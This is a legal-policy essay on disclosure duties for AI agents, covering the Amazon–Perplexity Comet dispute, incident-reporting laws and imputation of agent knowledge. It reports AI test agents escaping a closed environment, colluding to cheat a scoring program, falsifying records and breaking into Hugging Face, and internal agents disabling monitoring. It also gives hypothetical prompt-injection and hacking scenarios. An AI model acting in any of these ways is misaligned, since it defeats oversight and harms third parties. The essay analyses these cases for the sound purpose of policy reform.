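The most important American case on shopping agents began with a dispute over whether an agent has to identify itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves, but Comet sent the same user-agent string as Chrome. By Kaba's account, Amazon detected Comet in August 2025 and blocked it, and Perplexity released a version that got round the block within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November,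 alleging breaches of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and of a similar Californian law.

Amazon argues that it can't manage the risks from agents it can't recognise. One such risk is that an attacker might hijack Comet through prompt injection and reach a customer's account. Kaba's letter also says that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, and doesn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. In a later dispute, an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, saying that these apps should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

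Perplexity answers that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon does have a lot to protect. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's assistant, Rufus, reached more than 300 million users in 2025 and generated nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. Sellers also pay Amazon to place their products high in its search results, and an agent can ignore that placement.

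Amazon has a serious reason to want to know when Comet is present, because Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection. But that vulnerability doesn't explain why Amazon should control how a customer compares products.

A district judge temporarily barred Comet from password-protected parts of Amazon's site on 9 March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused her order a week later (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The central question in the appeal was who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity, explained that Comet has three parts: a browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside the browser, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. The models choose the next step, but only the browser communicates with Amazon.

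Amazon's lawyer replied at the hearing that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork calls this an accident of implementation, since Perplexity could run a smaller model on the user's computer, and adds that Amazon would probably be no happier with that.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that "whoever" means a person, and that the person accessing Amazon was the user, with the assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon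 Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court ruled only on access under the CFAA, on the facts before it, and did not decide that agents may hide. Ropes & Gray points out that the result might be different for an agent that runs on its company's own servers and contacts a shop directly. The court added in a footnote, quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

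That footnote matters to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users. Amazon's terms are a contract with its customers, so a customer whose browser hides its agent might be in breach, probably without knowing what string the browser sends. A deployer should therefore have to tell users when its agent doesn't identify itself to a site that requires it, because this fact is material to them as well as to the shop.

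Amazon has since turned to contract law itself. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

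### What an identified agent may lose

A site can easily turn away an agent that identifies itself. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon has blocked "ChatGPT-User", the program that fetches live web pages for ChatGPT, by name. Sites make such requests in a public file that automated visitors can choose to obey. In a Cloudflare test, ChatGPT-User read such a file and stopped. ChatGPT-User therefore stays out of Amazon, while Comet got in under Chrome's name until Amazon found another way to recognise it. If this continues, developers will learn that they lose customers by identifying their agents.

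A shop could also charge identified agents more. If it added 3%, a $425 record player would cost $437.75, and the user might never see the lower price. An auditor could test for this by requesting the same pages many times with and without the identifier. Agents that compare shops would limit the damage, but less so for goods that only one shop sells.

Identification could also make agents easier to manipulate. Educated Guesswork describes a hypothetical hotel that plants text on its booking page to tell the agent that its user now wants a big suite instead of the cheapest room. At present a guest might notice that text, but a hotel that could recognise agents could show it only to them.

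The European Law Institute's 2023 draft would prohibit sites from blocking AI agents, but a complete ban would go too far. Shops have good reasons to refuse an agent with a known security flaw, and restaurants to refuse one that hoards tables. A better rule would let sites exclude agents for conduct or security failures they can document, but prohibit them from charging customers more just because they used an agent. Sites would also have to give the reason for a refusal, so that the deployer could fix the problem or challenge it. Under this rule, Amazon's security objections could be grounds for excluding Comet, but its complaint that Comet bypasses the personalised shopping experience probably shouldn't be.

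### Keeping the user's limits secret

A seller needs to know that a buyer will pay, but doesn't need to know the most the buyer would pay. Suppose a dealer asks $450 for a record player but would accept $400, and a user has authorised an AI agent to spend up to $500. If the agent reveals that limit, the dealer has no reason to go below $450 and may try to raise the price. Under § 8.05, a legal agent would have to keep the limit confidential, and a deployer should require the same of its AI agent.

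The payment system can reassure the dealer without revealing the limit. A bank can approve a charge of $430 without disclosing whether it would have approved $500. Before the parties agree on a price, the deployer could guarantee a small deposit, such as the $60 for repairs. Neither method requires the agent to reveal its instructions or the user's wealth.

If the dealer asks for the limit, the agent should decline to answer rather than falsely claim that it is $410. American professional rules for lawyers, which tolerate some bluffing about the price a client would accept, are a poor model for software. A developer that trains an agent to misstate prices to sellers takes an unnecessary risk that the agent will later mislead its own user.

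An agent can also reveal the user's spending limit by accident. If it sets a shop's search filter to "under $500", the shop receives that number before any negotiation begins. The agent can avoid this by searching without the filter and discarding the expensive results itself. An identifier that stays the same for each user could also leak information by letting a shop link visits and learn that this user usually pays more after a day's delay. While browsing, the agent should therefore use an identifier that names the company behind it, and give the user's name only when it is ready to commit.

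## Reporting misconduct to public authorities

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a record player that has sold out. The agent breaks into the shop's system, cancels another customer's order, buys the record player and truthfully tells the user what it did. Because the user now has the record player, they have good reason to tell nobody. A duty to disclose only to the principal therefore doesn't help the shop or the other customer.

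Agency law rarely gets the facts to public authorities. Section 8.05 protects the principal's confidential information, and although an official comment lets a legal agent tell the police about the principal's crime, the agent doesn't have to. A developer testing its own agents can stay silent even more easily, because it is also the deployer and the user and so owes the facts only to itself. If it publishes a failure, it invites lawsuits and closer regulation, while others get most of the benefit. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

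A duty to report incidents to a public authority is meant to overcome this reluctance, but it works only if it covers the failures companies would rather not disclose. The break-ins of 2026 were the first serious test.

### The main rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will apply from 1 January 2027. In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how these developers can comply.

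| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
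| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The same, but 5 days for cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | No general duty to publish reports | No general duty to publish reports |
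| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mostly for member states to set | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the Act |

Both state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They define a critical safety incident identically, as any of these events:

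- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

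A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments limited most reportable incidents to those causing actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

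The deadlines start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, which a company could read as the day its lawyers decide that the event qualifies. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. New York's trigger is closer to § 8.11's "should know" standard and harder for a company to delay.

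A report under either state law needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Follow-up information is optional, whereas the European code calls for updates about every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

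Both state laws require any developer above the computing threshold to report, but the attorney general can seek these penalties only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with less revenue that fails to report therefore breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

SB 53 also requires summaries of risk assessments, which may reveal more than its incident reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The rule covers only assessments that exist, so a developer that makes none has no summary to send. RAISE has a similar rule.

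None of these rules requires a company to tell the people its agent harmed. They also don't help someone who lost $25 on a record player or found their emails deleted. Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal for reports to the FTC would cover some of those cases.

### Postponement and federal law

Delay has affected Article 73 most. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules that classify them. Providers will have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027 at the earliest, when the Act's first logging duties also start. The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines for breaching it until 2 August 2026.

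In the United States, the threat comes from the federal government. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the Act is in tension with the administration's wish for one federal law. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law that would displace either of these.

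Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began registering large developers on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

Both states have prepared for a federal reporting rule. Each lets its office designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply with the federal standard instead. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's law doesn't require one, so a federal rule could leave California's emergency office with less information than it has now.

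### How the break-in at Hugging Face became public

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet during the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

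The California Attorney General's Office notes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

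The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. If the complaint is right, a deadline counted from when the company should have known would have started running well before Hugging Face called.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), summarizes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the report's opening on beSpacific (2026). OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, with the agents' original written reasoning.

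The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, these agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Others said they wanted solutions to particular tasks, or resources they could share.

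An agent's written reasoning can leave out its real motive, but the investigators also had the messages agents sent each other. Agents in separate environments could cooperate only by writing to each other, so these messages are better evidence of their plans than text they did not need to write. More than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, but those the investigators saw were crude and easy to notice. The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

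The investigation did not establish when OpenAI should have acted. OpenAI's terms excluded how well its safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, how good its own investigation was and how it planned to fix the problem. METR took no payment and praised OpenAI for giving outsiders so much data, but a regulator would have wanted to start with the questions OpenAI excluded.

According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

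### Whether anyone had to report it

SB 53 was the only one of the state laws in force in July. Arnold and Llerena tested the break-in against SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which Illinois has also adopted in a law that starts in 2027. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models, which has three elements, could apply.

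1. **Deception aimed at the developer.** Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, when public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding that they falsified records makes this element easier to satisfy. The agents mostly wanted to fool a scoring program, but OpenAI used that program to judge them.
2. **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** The agents were taking a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met.
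3. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial harm is a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

The third element is more open to dispute than that suggests. The statute lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control as dangerous conduct, and here hundreds of agents did both together. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue either that the element is met or that it isn't, and a company that would prefer not to report will choose the reading that doesn't require it to.

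California's emergency office took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The METR report, with its evidence of falsified records, came out more than two weeks after the hearing. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is fair, but this was no ordinary cybersecurity incident, because the break-in was carried out by hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer's control.

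The European code comes closer to covering the attack. OpenAI has signed it, and it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories should report within five days. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. By Greenblatt's account, an internal model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so it is unclear whether the code applied. If OpenAI filed a report, the AI Office had no duty to publish it.

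The deadlines would have mattered if a duty had applied. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 16 July, the day Hugging Face went public, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 19 July, the European code's five days on 21 July and California's 15 days on 31 July. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have come two days after New York's deadline, on the day of the European one and ten days before California's.

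Other incidents raised the same question:

| Incident | How the company learned of it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face told it | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Not publicly established | Reuters, in September |
| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | Its own review of transcripts | Anthropic, on 30 July |
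| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | While gathering transcripts for METR | Anthropic, by 9 September |

According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered neither the German incident nor Anthropic's. Anthropic's case is clearer because the company attributed its models' behaviour to recklessness and found no attempt at concealment, which rules out the deception category. But Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. So if a duty depends on why a model acted, whether it applies may depend on when the company analyses the incident.

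Anthropic knew of its first three break-ins only because it had searched its old transcripts. A law that requires a company to report only what it discovers would discourage such searches. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, because a company can then do a less rigorous one or skip it.

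### California's suit against OpenAI

Public authorities have had to rely on their general powers to find out more. In early August, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI directing it to keep everything related to the attack. They would have had less need to write if SB 53 contained Article 73's rule on preserving the system. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California issued one on 30 September.

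On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A loss of control can be minor, so the number alone doesn't establish how much danger there was. The higher figure came out because an authority demanded information, not through a state reporting law.

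The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies being secretive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

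Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not under SB 53's penalty provision. He claims that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline. These laws also allow remedies that SB 53 does not, including court orders to change the company's practices and the surrender of profits. The fines are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. California would need to prove 200 violations against each defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

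SB 53 could still become relevant because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and makes a large developer liable for breaking its own published safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released a new coding model (Fortune, 2026). This kind of case is easier to prove than a missed report because the company wrote the standard itself.

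Boone also reports that Bonta cited a later discovery. In October, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles SB 53's category for deceptive models more closely than the Hugging Face attack did, because these agents were working inside the company rather than being tested. California would still have to show an increased catastrophic risk. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

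### Employees and outside auditors

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

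An employee who claims retaliation has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

The protection is strong but covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and according to the Assembly's analysis, they removed contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law also doesn't protect companies hired to evaluate models, which are among the outsiders most likely to see an agent misbehave. An engineer who finds a falsified log by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower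 law, which protects employees who report violations of law. That engineer would face the same doubt as OpenAI's lawyers about whether the incident was reportable.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower protection and does not require outside audits. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

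Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have standards to audit against. An auditor who finds an unreported break-in will help the public only if the contract lets the auditor tell an authority. A drafter could require contracts to include that permission for any audit the law recognises.

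### What developers publish about their agents

Without incident reports, outsiders have to judge an agent from what its developer chooses to publish, which is usually very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

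An earlier edition, from 2025, covered 67 agents. It found a formal safety policy for 13 and a reported external safety evaluation for fewer than one in ten. The two editions chose their agents differently, so comparing them doesn't establish a trend, but both found that most developers publish no safety evidence about their agents.

The index predates the disclosures of summer 2026. It also counts documents, and a developer may test an agent thoroughly without publishing the results. But a buyer comparing two shopping agents can't use unpublished tests, and probably can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

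SB 53 does little to change this. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but a firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model has no such duty. Much of an agent's risk comes from its tools and permissions, which a report on the model may not describe.

### A trigger that a company can apply

Before a company files a report under SB 53, it must decide whether its model was deceptive and how much the model raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce that information. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or that expose a failure of safety or security.

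"Unexpected" is still a matter of judgement, so a drafter could use events that a company can establish from its logs:

- An agent gains access to a system that neither the company nor the user had permission to use.
- An agent disables monitoring or falsifies a record of its own actions.
- An agent reaches the internet from an environment that was meant to be closed.

Each of these would have covered the July attack, and none requires knowing what the agent intended. The first would also have covered Anthropic's four break-ins. Deceptive conduct or actual injury could then determine how much the company must report, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but not whether it must report.

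The first notice could be a single page, sent within 72 hours, that gives the date, lists the systems affected and says whether the incident is still going on. A full account could follow once the company has contained the problem. The company should also have to tell the owner of any affected system at once, preserve its records, and search past runs for similar cases.

Writing these reports would take little of a large company's time, though companies will object that there are too many. If each notice took two hours, OpenAI's 80 or so incidents would have taken one employee about a month. The authority's job is harder, since an emergency office may not have the staff to interpret the reports. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise lesser incidents in periodic reports, and sharing important ones with federal agencies that have the expertise. They also want clear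 confidentiality rules, because a detailed account of a break-in could help someone repeat it.

A change now has some support even within the industry. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. That is uncertain, because the vetoed bill also limited reportable incidents to those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Reviving it would bring back mandatory audits, but companies could still argue about whether a break-in had raised that risk enough to report.

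## Legal consequences when disclosure fails

Someone harmed by a company's silence often has to prove facts that only the company can find out. A user who learns months later about the $425 record player may need to show what the deployer knew, what went wrong in the agent and whether more care would have prevented it. The law can ease that burden by treating the company as knowing any information its agent had, by ordering it to hand over records, or by making it pay without proof of carelessness. Penalties can also make silence more expensive than disclosure, but badly designed ones give companies a reason not to look for problems.

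### Treating the principal as knowing

The rule of imputation, in section 5.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, treats a principal, in dealings with third parties, as having notice of any fact that the agent "knows or has reason to know", if the fact is material to the agent's duties. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an art collector who believes her painting is a genuine Vermeer, but whose agent sells it as one knowing that it is a forgery. Because the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the collector, the buyer can sue her for fraud or seek to return the painting for a refund.

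One traditional explanation is that the law presumes the agent passed the fact on. DeMott finds this inadequate because the rule applies even when the principal can prove that the agent kept quiet. Her explanation is that principals choose their agents, instruct them and decide how to pay them. An agent paid a commission only on completed sales has a reason not to mention a forgery, and a principal who could plead ignorance would have a reason to leave that arrangement in place.

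AI agents are not legal agents, so the imputation rule doesn't currently apply to them. But Mik reports that DeMott thinks, in her 2026 article, that applying it could "simplify litigation" and reduce the legal effects of opacity. Suppose a shop's AI sales agent receives a recall notice for a record player, then sells one without mentioning the recall, and it catches fire. With imputation, the customer would need to show only that the notice reached the agent, not that any employee read it. The shop couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody knows why the agent didn't mention the recall.

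The rule can also hurt the people a disclosure duty is meant to protect. In a case about Tamko roofing shingles, a federal appeals court held homeowners to an arbitration clause printed on packaging that their roofers had opened. The roofers were the homeowners' agents, so the court imputed their notice of the clause to the homeowners. If the same rule covered AI shopping agents, a user could lose the right to sue because of a clause that only software had processed.

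If the deployer were the user's legal agent, that user could not rely on imputation against it, because imputed knowledge affects the principal's relations with third parties, not with the agent (DeMott and Tan, 2025). The same limit would also prevent a deployer that hid the $425 offer from arguing that the user was deemed to know about it.

DeMott's explanation supports imputing an AI agent's knowledge to a business that deploys it, because the business chooses the agent's tools and can decide which facts the agent must pass to staff. A consumer can do little of this, so a statute that extended imputation to AI agents should exempt consumers.

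A business can't escape liability by keeping its agent ignorant, either. The law doesn't impute a principal's knowledge to the agent, but a principal may be liable for withholding a fact from the agent, knowing that the agent will mislead someone as a result. DeMott compares this to showing a buyer a published catalogue that the seller knows is wrong. The comparison suits AI agents because a catalogue, like software, isn't a legal agent. By the same reasoning, a provider could be liable if it keeps its 8% commission out of the model's instructions so that the agent will tell users it has no conflict of interest.

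### Agents that act against their principal

The law makes an exception when the agent acts against the principal's interests. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) says the exception covers conduct that is "entirely adverse" to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception* (updated August 2026), likewise requires that the agent acted solely for their own purposes or a third party's. Even then, the jury may hold the principal liable for acts within the agent's authority if the other side dealt with the agent in good faith, or if the principal knowingly took a benefit.

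A deployer might try to use this exception whenever its AI agent misbehaves. DeMott's examples suggest that this should fail when the deployer's own incentives made the misbehavior predictable. In one, a buyer's agent hides a creditor's claim on a property because he would lose his commission if the sale fell through. The law imputes his knowledge to the buyer because the buyer's payment terms made his silence predictable. In another, the seller bribes the agent to hide the claim. The creditor then can't rely on imputation, because the incentive came from the seller.

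Training creates incentives in a similar way. If an agent hides a failed task because its training rewarded reports that looked successful, the company that trained it is in much the same position as the buyer who set the commission. Prompt injection is more like the bribe, because a stranger who plants "don't mention the recall" on a web page influences the agent from outside. But under the exception's limits, a customer who bought the record player in good faith should still be able to hold the shop to what its agent knew.

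### How much an AI agent knows

Mik advises caution about DeMott's suggestion. Imputation was designed for human knowledge, whereas what a model learned in training is stored in its weights and is hard to extract. Imputation might also mean that a company is deemed to know every material fact that its AI processed, or even could have inferred. A model trained on much of the public internet may have processed thousands of recall notices, and it would be unreasonable to treat every shop that uses it as having read them all.

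This objection is strong for facts in the training data but much weaker for facts in a log. If the log shows that the recall notice reached the model two minutes before the sale, nobody has to extract anything from the weights. American law also limits what it imputes from human agents, and most of these limits have a workable counterpart for software:

| Kind of fact | American rule for a human agent | Possible rule for an AI agent |
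|---|---|---|
| Learned before the job | Usually imputed if the agent still remembers it | Leave out facts found only in the training data |
| Forgotten | Not imputed, though some courts presume that the agent remembers recent facts | Count the model's input for the task and any memory it retrieved |
| Confidential to someone else | Not imputed | Leave out other users' sessions |
| Suggested by warning signs | Imputed if the agent had reason to know it | Count warning signs in the log, such as a recall notice the agent didn't open |

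The rule on earlier knowledge departs most from American law. In an English case from 1884, a company's secretary learned at a relative's funeral that someone had a claim on shares in the company. The court did not treat the company as knowing this, because he wasn't there on company business. American courts mostly disregard where an agent learned a fact, reasoning that a mind can't be divided into compartments. An AI agent's information can be divided, at least between its training and the input for a particular task, so the English approach suits it better.

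Even with these limits, a company would be responsible for far more than its staff could read. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day and opens 30 pages for each would process 300,000 pages. That volume isn't a sufficient objection, because the law already imputes to large companies what thousands of employees know, and software can search pages that nobody reads. A sensible rule would treat the deployer as knowing the facts that reached the agent during a task and were material to it, but only in claims about that task. This imputed knowledge shouldn't be enough to convict an employee of a crime that requires actual knowledge.

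A deployer could undermine this rule by keeping no log. Courts therefore also need a rule for missing evidence.

### Disclosure orders and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that run online. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes each easier to establish:

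- **Disclosure orders:** a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- **Presumption of defect:** the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
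- **Presumption of causation:** once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty:** if proof is still excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court must then presume it.

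The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a user asks an online assistant to remove duplicate photos, and it deletes the only copies of the family's pictures. The user can show the request and the empty folder, which should make the claim plausible. The court can then order the provider to produce its log and the agent's instructions. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it complies but no expert can explain the deletion, the rule on excessive difficulty may apply. Under the Directive's preamble, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

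Under these rules, the manufacturer bears much of the risk when evidence about its product is hard to get. A claimant who received mostly redacted messages, as California says it did from OpenAI, could ask the court to presume a defect. However, a defendant must disclose only evidence it has, so one that never kept a log may have nothing to hand over. The preamble partly addresses this by extending the presumption to products that lack legally required means of logging. But the EU's AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems, and not before December 2027.

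The Directive also excludes many of the losses that disclosure duties address. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally, but not purely financial loss. The buyer of the $450 record player therefore couldn't use it to recover $25. Hugging Face couldn't use it either, because only natural persons can claim. The Meta researcher would have difficulty in Europe too, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

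Where the Directive applies, a company can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability. The European Commission proposed similar help with evidence for negligence claims over AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In American federal courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A court can also tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should have preserved them for litigation and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. A deployer that routinely deletes its logs after a week, before anyone has complained, would usually avoid that penalty.

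### Negligence or strict liability

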